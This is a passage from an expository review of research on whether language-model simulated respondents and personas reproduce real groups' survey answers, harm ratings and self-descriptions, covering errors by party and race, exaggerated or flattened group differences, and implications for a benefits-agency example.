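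Other studies support the finding about Republicans. Shor and colleagues compared a wide range of models with the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, in which more than 17,000 Americans answered 30 policy questions. Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-5 mini's was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 33 for Republicans and 20 for Democrats. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found the same pattern for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On its question about vaccine safety, errors were also larger for people with less education, though the least educated group had only 21 members. Family income made no detectable difference after controlling for other traits, so the link with disadvantage does not appear on every question.

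Republicans are not a marginalised group and write a great deal about their own views, so the shortage of first-hand writing that the argument from text relies on can't explain these errors. Shor and colleagues cite several studies that found a liberal lean in models' own answers. If a persona only partly overrides that lean, its answers would be least accurate for conservatives. Errors for Black adults or people without work could have a different cause and might need a different fix.

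Rare combinations of traits should be a harder test. Shor and colleagues conclude that performance "deteriorates substantially" for groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures are mixed and come from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old.

| Group | Real respondents | Mean error | Majority on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 17 points | 27 of 30 questions |
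| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 21 points | 27 of 30 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29 points | 25 of 30 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27 points | 15 of 30 |

The simulation picked the majority view among Black Republicans no more often than a coin toss would, yet its mean error was slightly smaller for them than for White Republicans. Black Republicans may be close to evenly divided on many of these policies, in which case a small error would be enough to reverse the predicted majority. The real figures for the 121 Black Republicans are also uncertain by 4 or 5 points. In this table, the size of the error depends much more on a group's party than on its rarity.

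The draft's other warning is that simulated support can depend on the order of facts in the prompt. Shor and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts in 200 respondents' profiles 100 times, without changing the facts or the wording. For each policy, the highest and lowest levels of support that GPT-3.5 Turbo produced differed by 6 to 20 points, and the gap was 10 points or more on 13 of the 30 questions. These are the extremes of 100 runs. The standard deviation was 1 to 4 points, so two random orderings would usually agree much more closely.

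Newer models have related problems. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, about 10% of the predictions changed, compared with 1% to 3% when the same prompt was run again. A difference of a few points between two simulated groups could easily depend on choices like the order of the answer options.

### Do models exaggerate differences or shrink them?

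Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate the differences between groups. For each question and each way of dividing people into groups, they measured the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups. The typical gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6's simulated answers was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap between education levels was less than 5 points among real respondents and 74 points among simulated ones.

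Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the typical simulated difference between groups was about a fifth of its real size. They used 1,000 people from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 from a 2023 survey on national identity. For each person, a model received 15 demographic facts and eight earlier answers, then gave a probability for every option on a new question. The team checked about 2,500 group differences that the real surveys had established. In the Pew data, the view that the federal government should not make it a priority to reduce economic inequality was 20 percentage points less common among Black people than among White people. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

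The models reproduced some differences much better than others. Wang and colleagues split the Pew questions into those about people's own circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about attitudes, such as what causes inequality. The typical model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances and 22% of those in attitudes. They describe the split as exploratory, but the pattern also held for differences of 20 points or more, where the figures were 92% and 34%.

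But the type of question cannot explain why the two studies disagree. Nearly all of Chen and colleagues' questions were about attitudes, including abortion, gun permits, trust in other people and confidence in banks. If models generally compressed differences in attitudes, Chen and colleagues should have found this too. Several other differences between the studies do help to explain the disagreement.

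| | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Party or ideology in the profile | Yes, for the US questions | No |
| Form of the answer | One answer per simulated person | A probability for each option |
| Differences counted | All, including those close to zero | Only real ones of at least 5 points |
| Typical size of simulated difference | 2.3 to 2.5 times the real one (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | About a fifth of the real one (median of eleven open models) |

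Whether a model gives probabilities or single answers may matter most. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, averaging the probabilities from a model with perfect information about both groups gives the true gap of 10 points. But Chen and colleagues got their figures by telling the model to "predict how this specific person would answer". The best prediction is "agree" for anyone in the first group and "disagree" for anyone in the second, so a model that always gave its best prediction would turn the 10-point gap into a 100-point one, even if its estimates for both groups were correct. A model that wrongly estimated agreement at 51% and 49% would also produce a 100-point gap. So the same model could shrink group differences in its probabilities and exaggerate them in its single answers.

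Two other studies fit this account. Pew also took one answer per twin, and a chapter of its report, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), describes exaggerated differences between groups and some answers that look nearly universal. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) instead asked models to predict the average answer in each society, and every model's predictions varied less between societies than the real survey results did. But the form of the answer is probably not the only cause. Chen and colleagues also asked for probabilities, and another of their measures showed that the models still tied opinions too closely to demographics.

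Party is another likely cause of the exaggeration. Chen and colleagues' US prompts included each person's party and political views. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% among simulated ones. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 GSS on 52 attitudes and found that simulated people's opinions are much more strongly correlated with one another than real people's. A real conservative may well distrust banks and favour legal marijuana, but a simulated one is more likely to hold the standard set of conservative views. Wang and colleagues' prompts included no party label. Party can't explain the exaggeration on the World Values Survey, though, because the profiles there left out politics.

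The two results also diverge because the studies counted different gaps between groups. Wang and colleagues looked only at gaps that exist among real people, so they could not find ones that appear only in the simulation. Chen and colleagues included cases where real groups barely differ, and in those cases even a modest simulated gap is many times the real one.

Chance probably adds to their figures too. They simulated only about 100 people per question, or about 14 in each of seven political categories. If real people in every category were evenly split, random samples of 14 would typically put the highest and lowest categories about 36 points apart. The effect is probably smaller here because simulated answers vary less than real ones, but the real gaps used for comparison come from the full survey, so chance adds almost nothing to them. Chance cannot explain the most extreme results,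 because with samples of this size it would make politics appear to account for about 6% of the variation in confidence in banks, far less than 67%.

Finally, the amount of compression varies by model. In Wang and colleagues' Pew data, the typical simulated difference ranged from 1% of its real size for one small model to 85% for Gemma 4 31B, with the commercial model GPT-6.1 Terra at 64%. The larger models compressed less, but even the best reproduced only about 60% of the real differences.

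Chen and colleagues varied the form of the answer on its own, but neither team did the same for party labels or for the choice of which differences to count, so it is unclear how much each feature contributes to the conflict. Ratto's results suggest that the errors don't all run in one direction. He found that models shrank differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and that different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. A team therefore can't correct its simulation by scaling every difference up or down.

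### What the models get right about groups

A simulation could shrink every difference between groups to a fifth of its real size and still rank the differences correctly, which would help a team decide where to look first. The best evidence for this comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study that tested whether a model could rank questions by how much two groups differ on them. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. To estimate the best achievable result, the study also used one random half of the real respondents to predict the other half.

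| Groups compared | Model predicting half the respondents | Other half predicting them |
|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Black and White respondents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.03 | 0.35 |

For place and employment, the model did almost as well as a second set of real people. It did noticeably worse for race, and its ranking for ideology was useless, although conservatives and liberals differed so little on these questions that there was little to rank. These results are much better than the general record suggests. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review covering 19 reports on differences between groups, concludes that accuracy varies by demographic trait and by country, and that small groups need separate evaluation.

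Ranking groups fails completely when the simulation reverses the difference between them. In the Pew data, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. In seven of Wang and colleagues' eleven models, atheists were more likely to say this. Across both surveys, about one in nine of the differences that the models detected were in the wrong direction. Among differences by ethnic origin in the national identity survey, almost half were.

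The profiles contained enough information for the models to do better. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard regression to other people's answers, using the same demographic facts and earlier answers that the models received. It reproduced 82% of the differences in the Pew data and reversed none. The regression can't forecast reactions to a new system, because it needs real answers to the question at hand. But its accuracy means that the argument from labels explains only a small part of the models' failure here.

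Wang and colleagues also found that the models relied mostly on a person's profile, even when given eight of that person's earlier answers. They kept the answers but replaced each profile with that of a randomly chosen person. Among real people, those with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. Among the simulated people, the gap was 51 points when they were grouped by the income in the swapped profile, but only 2 points when they were grouped by their true income.

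Companies and researchers often validate synthetic respondents by confirming that they reproduce well-known differences, such as the one between rich and poor people in owning shares. This check is much less reassuring than it appears, because a model can pass it using the group label alone. A simulated twin of a particular claimant might pass every such check while giving the answers of a typical claimant.

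### From opinions to harm

Fixed-choice survey questions can't test whether a simulation would identify an affected group or a harm unprompted. Attitude questions come closer to testing judgments of severity, because both involve rating something on a scale. But rating approval of a government programme is very different from rating how severe it would be to go six weeks without money.

Questions about people's lives may be more relevant, because what a system does to someone often depends on their circumstances. Ratto reports that, on specific questions, the models erased differences between groups in reported access to services and other aspects of lived experience, while exaggerating other differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity.

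Suppose the benefit-screening system gives flagged claimants two weeks to send a doctor's letter. Two-thirds of claimants live near a surgery with available appointments, and 10% of them would miss the deadline. The other third live where appointments are scarce, and 40% of them would miss it. Overall, 20% would miss it. A simulation that left out the difference between the groups would predict 20% for each. Its average would be right, but the team would wrongly conclude that the deadline affects both groups equally.

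Ratto's finding seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose models kept most differences in circumstances. The results may differ because the circumstances in that study were mainly household finances, which follow closely from the income, age and education in the profile. Access to a doctor also depends on local provision, which a profile barely covers. The data from Wang and colleagues weakly support this, since the models reproduced about 83% of the differences in circumstances between income groups, but only 30% of those between people who attend religious services more and less often. If this explanation is right, simulations will be most reliable about hardships that anyone could infer from a low income, and least reliable about the local obstacles that, according to the argument from experience, outsiders miss.

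Exaggeration causes a different problem. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones, though small samples probably inflate those figures too. A false alarm about a group may take only a few conversations to check, but a team that consulted only the group its simulation flagged could easily use its one round of interviews on the wrong people.

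Surveys also provide the least information about the smallest groups. Wang and colleagues compared only groups with at least 30 usable answers, which in a sample of 1,000 excludes any group that makes up less than about 3% of respondents. Their Pew sample included only people who answered in English. A claimant who is homeless, or who needs an interpreter to read the agency's letters, would probably not appear in these comparisons.

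## Ratings of offence and harm, group by group

Researchers can test severity more directly than with an opinion survey by asking a model and members of a group how offensive or harmful the same text is.

### What a profile does to a model's ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind. They used 43,402 ratings from Orlikowski and colleagues' collection, in which 971 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were, or how intimate tweets were. Twenty-three open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters then rated the same 7,210 texts on the same five-point scales. Each model rated a text once without a profile, and again with profiles that gave one or two traits (gender, age, race or education) of the people who had rated it.

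The team compared each answer with the ratings of real people who had those traits. They used the score s, based on the earth mover's distance, where 1 is a perfect match. The effect of a profile is

Δs = s(with the profile) − s(without it)

Both scores use the same text and raters, so a positive Δs means the profile brought the model closer to the group, and a negative Δs means it moved the model further away.

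Even without a profile, the models matched White raters better than Black raters across the three tasks, by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. They also matched people with a college degree better than people with more or less education. Part of the racial gap comes from the data, because a group with more raters per text has more spread-out ratings, which are easier to match. When the team kept only one random rating per group for each text, much of the gap disappeared for base models, but every tuned model was still closer to White raters. The pattern was weaker for offensiveness, the task most relevant to harm, where three of the twelve tuned models were no longer closer to White raters than to Black raters, and nine were closest to people with no education beyond high school.

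Adding a profile made almost no difference to the tuned models on average, because gains for some groups cancelled losses for others. Across the three tasks, profiles improved the models' match with White people and men but worsened it with Black people, Asian people and women. The losses were largest on offensiveness. In the table below, ratings run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point scale is 0.25.

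| Profile | Real difference from the average rater | Shift in tuned models' ratings | Change in match (Δs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | −0.087 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |

Black raters found the comments about a fifth of a step more offensive than the average rater did. Giving the models a Black rater's profile raised their ratings too, but by about 50% too much. Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average rater did, yet a woman's profile also raised the models' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile moves a model towards a stereotype of the group, in this case that its members take offence easily.

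The profile made the match worse because the tuned models' ratings were generally too high already. Overshooting alone would not have caused the loss. If the models had started at the human average, 0.052 below Black raters, a shift of 0.080 would have left them only 0.028 above. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more its match with the group fell (a correlation of −0.93).

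On politeness, the same kind of shift improved the match with people's ratings. Without a profile, the models rated the emails at 0.38 on average, while people rated them at 0.58, and most profiles raised the models' ratings. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. Asian raters, for example, found the emails less polite than the average rater did, but their profile made the tuned models rate the emails as more polite. A company that validated its personas on these emails would have seen better scores and could easily have concluded that the personas captured something about each group.

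### How much of this comes from tuning

Across the three tasks combined, adding a profile improved the base models' match with every group and helped 10 of the 11 models. The average gain was small, at 0.014. It rose to 0.032 on the team's cruder check, which used only top answers, so the gain did not come only from spreading probability over many answers.

Some of that gain is unrelated to groups, because base models rated the comments as too offensive and most profiles lowered their ratings. Subtracting the shift for a White profile from the shift for a Black profile removes any effect the two share and gives a rough measure of what the models predict about race.

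| Task | Real gap, Black minus White raters | Gap in base models | Gap in tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Intimacy | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Politeness | 0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |

On offensiveness, the base models reproduced the racial gap almost exactly, while the tuned models exaggerated it by half. This fits the idea that tuning adds an exaggerated link between being Black and taking offence. Safety training may be a cause, since it teaches models to treat remarks about minorities with particular care, but the experiment did not separate the stages of tuning. On politeness, both kinds of model got the gap backwards, so the base models did not have a general understanding of the two groups for tuning to spoil.

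These results don't justify switching to a base model, because even without a profile, tuned models matched people better than base models did. The average difference was 0.077, several times what a base model gained from a profile. Occhipinti and colleagues explain this by separating two errors: misjudging a text for everyone, and missing how one group differs from the rest. Tuning reduced only the first. A tuned model with no profile may be the better choice for a team that needs one number, although it will lean towards the groups that models already match best.

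Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller models did. The prompt's wording mattered more than model size. When the team presented the profile as an interview in which the model described itself, tuned models got worse at matching the ratings of all 16 groups tested, including White people and men. The finding that profiles help majorities therefore depends on the prompt, but the loss for Black raters appeared with both prompts.

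The evidence covers three tasks in English and three racial groups. Occhipinti and colleagues left out Hispanic raters, non-binary raters and people who had not reached high school because there were too few of them. Ratings from Black and Asian people were also sparse, but the loss for Black women on offensiveness remained clear when the team resampled the raters and models (95% interval from −0.132 to −0.051). The models are all open, with at most 70 billion parameters, and are well behind the best commercial systems. The raters all judged other people's words, and their ratings may not predict how badly something like a wrongly stopped payment would affect them.

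### Ableism ratings in English and Hindi

Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, had disabled people and language models rate social media comments aimed at disabled people. They took 100 comments from a dataset built on disabled people's own accounts, 85 of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 15 not, and translated each into casual and formal Hindi. 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rated the comments for toxicity and ableism, with three to five ratings per comment. Four American and four Indian models also rated them, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt told each model to act as a system that identifies harmful speech, so the audit tests a model's own judgment of severity, not its ability to play a disabled person.

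These are the average ableism ratings for the English comments.

| Rater | 85 ableist comments | 15 other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in India | 6.97 | 2.43 |
| Disabled people in the US | 6.47 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (US) | 9.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o (US) | 8.98 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | 8.32 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (US) | 7.61 | 0.70 |
| Nanda (India) | 7.04 | 2.29 |
| Gajendra (India) | 6.98 | 3.91 |
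| Krutrim 2 (India) | 6.37 | 0.13 |
| Airavata (India) | 4.01 | 1.18 |

All four American models rated the ableist comments as more ableist than disabled people in either country did, but they rated the other 15 comments lower than Indian participants did. The models' ratings separated acceptable from unacceptable remarks more sharply than disabled people's ratings did.

Phutane and Vashistha's summary that the Indian models underrate harm is true of toxicity, but not of every model on ableism. All four models' average toxicity ratings were below the Indian participants', while Nanda and Gajendra almost exactly matched the participants' average for ableism. But a model can match the average without understanding the comments. Gajendra's response agreed with a comment that autism isn't a disability, a view that Indian participants strongly rejected.

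The averages also obscure differences in how American and Indian participants read the same comment. "It's amazing how positive you are!" scored 5.28 for ableism among American participants, many of whom found it passive aggressive or ignorant, but 1.63 among Indian participants, who mostly took it as encouragement. Indian participants gave "Are you sure your partner loves you?" the higher rating, 8.13, because it plays on the fear that a partner stays out of pity, while Americans thought it rude but hardly ableist (0.67). For a comment about having attended a charity event for someone's disability, the American models averaged 6.18, close to the American participants' 5.78 but far from the Indian participants' 2.8. So a model's rating can be nearly right for one group and overstate the harm for another with the same disability label.

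Most models' scores did not change significantly when the models were told that the reader was in India. Nanda's ableism ratings fell slightly, from 7.04 to 6.71, which moved them below the Indian participants' average.

In Hindi, the models' errors shifted towards missing harm. Indian participants gave similar ratings in both languages, but GPT-4o and Gemini rated the comments significantly lower in both casual and formal Hindi. Llama and Claude gave lower toxicity ratings in both forms but lower ableism ratings only in formal Hindi. For "What is wrong with you?", the American models' average toxicity rating dropped from 8.32 to 3.17. Most of the Indian models also gave some lower ratings in Hindi, but Nanda's ratings did not change significantly. The audit's claim that every model was more tolerant in Hindi is therefore slightly overstated.

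Indian participants found casual Hindi less toxic than formal Hindi, because a blunt question that sounds intrusive from a stranger can sound affectionate from a friend. Llama and Claude, however, rated the casual versions as more harmful.

The Indian sample was small. The researchers recruited the people who rated Hindi comments through personal contacts and disability organisations, and those who rated English comments through an online panel, so the stable ratings across languages come from different groups of people. Companies have since replaced the American models with newer ones, which may handle Hindi better. But the audit shows that translating a prompt can change the direction of a model's error, which a team testing only in English would miss.

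### Comparing fidelity across groups

Arif Khan and colleagues compared people's and models' ratings of identity groups and proposed a measure of whether a model is equally faithful for everyone. They first computed the Wasserstein distance (also called the earth mover's distance) between the two sets of ratings. On average it was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which they calculated from differences within the human ratings, so ordinary variation in the human sample doesn't explain the mismatch.

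Arif Khan and colleagues' Fidelity Parity Ratio compares how closely a model's ratings match people's ratings across subgroups. A ratio of 1 means equal fidelity, and they treat values below four-fifths as a sign of unequal fidelity. US employment regulators use a similar rule of thumb, under which a hiring process needs scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. All five models had ratios below four-fifths on disability, race and three other traits.

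A parity ratio does not measure accuracy. Suppose fidelity runs from 0 to 1 and a model scores 0.9 for one group and 0.6 for another. The ratio is 0.67, which fails. A model that scores 0.3 for both groups has a ratio of 1, even though it is worse for both. A team should look at the lowest group's fidelity as well as the ratio.

The ratio doesn't give the direction of the error either, and the direction varies between studies. In Arif Khan and colleagues' study, the harsher ratings of marginalised groups extended to transgender women. But *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which used factorial surveys that vary the traits of invented people and measure how the ratings change, found that most models, particularly tuned ones, rated transgender people more positively than human respondents did. This conflict could arise if a model does not penalise an individual transgender candidate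 but still reproduces negative stereotypes when asked about transgender women in general, although the studies also used different models and participants.

The main warning from both studies for simulated stakeholders is that a model can treat the same group too harshly in one task and too generously in another.

### Overstated harm and missed harm

A simulation can overstate a harm by rating it worse than the group does, or miss a harm by rating it so low that the team does nothing about it. Most measures of fidelity count these errors equally, but they have different consequences for a team deciding what to fix.

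An overstated harm is easier to catch than a missed one, because it goes near the top of the list and somebody will probably ask the affected people about it before spending much money. Nobody asks about a missed harm, which goes near the bottom. Overstating every harm by the same amount wouldn't change the order of the list, so a cautious team may not benefit from choosing a model that overstates everything.

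Overstatement becomes a problem when it is uneven. In this invented example, the benefits agency can fix only two of four faults. Claimants would rate all four as shown, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Fault | Claimants | Simulation that adds 2 to everything | Uneven simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments stop for six weeks during a check | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Form times out for people using screen readers | 7 | 9 | 7 |
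| Letters have a condescending tone | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Caseworkers see an old phone number | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The agency would fix the right two faults if it followed the first simulation, but with the second it would rewrite the letters and repair the form while payments kept stopping. When the budget is fixed, overstating one harm can leave another unfixed, just as missing it would.

The studies give some reason to expect such uneven errors. In the ableism audit, the American models rated a condescending remark far higher than Indian participants did. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that models' threshold for calling a comment hateful depends on which group the comment targets. For comments about Jewish people, for example, most language models marked features of hatefulness more readily than the measurement model predicted. If an agency used a language model with this bias to rank harms to several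 groups, some harms would rank higher because of who they affect, not how bad they are. Models also miss some harms systematically, as Giskard's *StereoTales* found when it compared the judgments of 247 people with those of 23 models on stereotypes in stories the models had written.

Overstating harm can also hurt the group directly. Phutane and Vashistha warn that a moderation system too sensitive to ableism may remove disabled people's own posts about discrimination, because those posts are often angry and quote abuse. A system that is not sensitive enough leaves ableist abuse online.

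A fixed correction won't solve this, because a team that lowered its model's ratings to offset the model's overreaction to English comments would make the errors worse in Hindi.

### When a model does better than a few real people

All these comparisons treat the group's real ratings as known, but in practice a team may have answers from three people or from none. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a model is often the better source in this situation. They asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, rather than to play a member of the group. They then compared the estimates with the real percentages for 120 online comments, each rated by an average of about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people.

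For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the combined ratings of three to five women. A single model estimate was also more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many members of the group would find a comment toxic.

The statistics behind this are simple. If a share p of the group finds a comment toxic, the average of n random members' yes-or-no ratings has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. A model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its squared error is roughly b², where b is the distance between its estimate and the truth. The model is therefore more accurate than n people as long as

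n < p(1 − p)/b²

Suppose half of all women find a comment toxic. A model that estimates 70% is off by 20 points, but is still more accurate on average than a sample of six randomly chosen women. A model that estimates 60% is as accurate as a sample of 25. This advantage is real, but it is mostly due to how imprecise small samples are when a group is divided. If opinion on every comment were evenly split, a model that matched three to five women would typically be off by 22 to 29 points. The error would be smaller on comments that most people agree about.

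The result also partly reflects knowledge that isn't specific to the group. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average person did, so a model that ignored gender would have done well for women. To separate knowledge of a group from knowledge of the average person, Amin and colleagues tested whether estimates tracked how the difference between two groups varied from comment to comment.

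The best model's predictions of how men's and women's ratings would differ had a correlation of 0.34 with the real differences. People estimating their own group's ratings reached 0.27, which was not significantly lower. For differences between men and non-binary people, the human correlation was 0.31. Three of the models did significantly worse, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.08, but GPT-5.1 did about as well as people at low to moderate reasoning settings. The models were good at judging how toxic a comment was in general, but most were poor at judging when non-binary people would rate it differently from men.

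This largely removes the conflict with Occhipinti and colleagues, who found that tuned models judge texts well for people as a whole but represent particular groups badly. Amin and colleagues also compared six base models with their tuned versions, with similar results. Tuning made the estimates much more consistent but generally increased their average bias. For the mid-sized Gemma 3 model, the average error in estimates for women rose from about 1 percentage point to 10. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in that average, so the base model may still have been inaccurate on individual comments.

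Asking a model for a percentage might still be better than asking it to play a person, since it needs only the group's average and not its full range of views. But it may also exaggerate the differences between groups, which role-play tends to understate. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), models that responded to open-ended material as members of a group gave similar answers whichever group they represented. When they predicted a group's answers instead, the results were polarised and highly stereotyped. People making the same predictions exaggerated only moderately and kept much more of the variety.

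Letting models reason before answering did not reliably improve their estimates either. Given a comment that included the words "men are trash", one version of Qwen3 reasoned that non-binary people were not its target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic. The real figure was 89%, so a team relying on the estimate might have ignored the harm. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react. This made some models' estimates better and others' worse, depending on whether they had started too high or too low.

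Error also tended to be higher for smaller and more specific groups. In a second dataset, of conversations with a chatbot, all 16 models tested were less accurate about college-educated women than about college-educated people overall, and least accurate about college-educated Black or Latina women. But several models were more accurate about young men with no education beyond high school than about young people in general, perhaps because those men are well represented in training data. Amin and colleagues recommend human raters for small, specific groups, and for decisions where people are entitled to speak for themselves.

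For the benefits agency, the formula gives a rough idea of when to stop relying on the model. If claimants with fluctuating illnesses are evenly divided on whether a fault is serious, the average of ten randomly chosen claimants will typically be about 16 points off. The model would have to be closer than that to be more useful than asking ten claimants, and its error is likely to be largest for this kind of group.

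## How simulated people describe themselves and their lives

Ratings and survey answers cover only what a researcher has already written down, so a harm that nobody listed can surface only if people answer in their own words. Several studies have compared free-text answers or interviews, mostly about people's lives and opinions rather than planned AI systems.

### Closer to members or to outsiders

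In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected free-text answers from 3,200 Americans. (They introduced the term misportrayal, and are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who measured compression in surveys.) The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves, and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all mid-2023 versions) then answered each question 100 times as a member of each group.

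One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two were about views on political topics such as immigration or healthcare. Others were narrower tasks, such as explaining whether a comment was toxic.

To test for misportrayal, the team measured whether simulated answers were closer to members' answers or to outsiders' imitations, after removing giveaway phrases such as "as a woman". One measure used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each simulated answer x, it found the nearest answer from a member and the nearest from an outsider:

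Δ = average over x of [distance(x, nearest member) − distance(x, nearest outsider)]

A positive Δ means the model sounds more like the outsiders. Five other measures used shared words, average distances or five-point ratings of the answers. Applying all six measures to four models gives 24 tests per question. The table shows the number of tests in which the model was significantly closer to outsiders.

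| Persona | Life in America (24 tests) | Political views (48 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | no majority | 27 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 |

On the narrower tasks, simulated answers were no closer to outsiders than to members.

The result for White people fits the argument from text better than it fits marginalisation as the cause. White Americans write a great deal but seldom describe themselves as White, so text that uses the label often comes from other people. Other people also often write about non-binary people and people with impaired vision. A label in the prompt may therefore steer a model towards text others have written about a group, however much its members write themselves. When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being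 unable to see pictures of crowds at the border, which sounds like a sighted person's guess about what a blind person would mention.

If labels are the problem, names should work better, because people's names often appear beside what they write. Prompts with names such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black men and women, though they didn't close the gap entirely or help on every model. Names helped less with White personas, and they can't indicate traits such as impaired vision.

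The misportrayal result may be somewhat inflated because some participants probably used chatbots. One researcher read some of the answers about life in America and judged that 6 of the 100 imitations of non-binary people by outsiders were machine-written, as were 2 of the 100 answers from non-binary people themselves. For women, the figures were 8 and 0. The team had no reliable way to filter these answers out and left them in. Including them would make outsiders look more like models. Outsiders' imitations may also resemble simulated answers because both lack personal detail, even where they express different opinions.

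### A hundred answers with few views

Flattening was more widespread than misportrayal. Wang and colleagues found less variety in the simulated answers than in group members' answers for nearly every model, identity and measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible ratings. The comparison of ratings is slightly unfair because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, but the measures based on wording and meaning also showed less variety in the simulated answers.

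The models' answers about being non-binary left out experiences that real participants described. The models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if every non-binary person used "they". One real participant wrote about using both "he" and "they", and another about who "qualifies" as non-binary in other people's eyes.

Wang and colleagues blame the flattening on training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because a perfect base model would still produce rare views. All four models had also gone through further training as assistants, so the experiment can't show which stage caused the flattening. Safety training can't be the only cause, because Wizard Vicuna Uncensored also gave flat answers, even though its developers had removed moralising answers from its training examples.

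Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, can make its text more varied. At temperature T, a word's probability becomes proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its original probability. With GPT-4, the team tried 1.2 and 1.4 as well as the default of 1. At 1.4, the text was as varied as people's in its choice of words but not on any measure of meaning, and some of it was nonsense.

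The formula helps explain why. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increases a word's chance from 2% to about 6%, but it makes a one-in-a-million word about 50 times more likely, and there are thousands of such words at every step. A rare harm is an unusual idea that a person can express in ordinary words, so making every word more random is a poor way to find it.

Arif Khan and colleagues distinguish invalid answers, which fail to capture what a study is about, from epistemic injustice, which occurs when a model systematically misrepresents certain groups as sources of knowledge. Flattening affected almost every group, so it makes simulated answers less valid in general. It probably does the most damage in groups whose members' circumstances vary widely, such as claimants whose illnesses take different courses.

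### When the label takes over

Lutz and colleagues had five open models write self-descriptions and social media biographies as members of 15 groups, which combined five racial or ethnic categories with three genders, and compared the results across prompt formats. To find stereotypes, they counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for a group than for a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). To measure semantic diversity, they converted each text into an embedding and averaged the distance between every pair of texts from the same group and prompt format. Many marked words and low diversity suggest that a model is repeating one stereotyped description of a group.

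Non-binary personas had the most marked words and the least diversity. Among racial and ethnic groups, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas did worst on these measures. Typical marked words were "gender" and "identity" for non-binary people, "faith" and "hospitality" for Middle Eastern men, "vibrant" and "proud" for Hispanic women, and "resilience" for Black women and men. For White men they were "beer", "computer" and "outdoor", which refer to things a person might do or own.

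Some models switched languages. One wrote almost 99% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when told in English to think of a Hispanic person, but none when it received the same label in an interview format. The interview format had the same effect on three of the other models, but not on Llama 3.1 8B.

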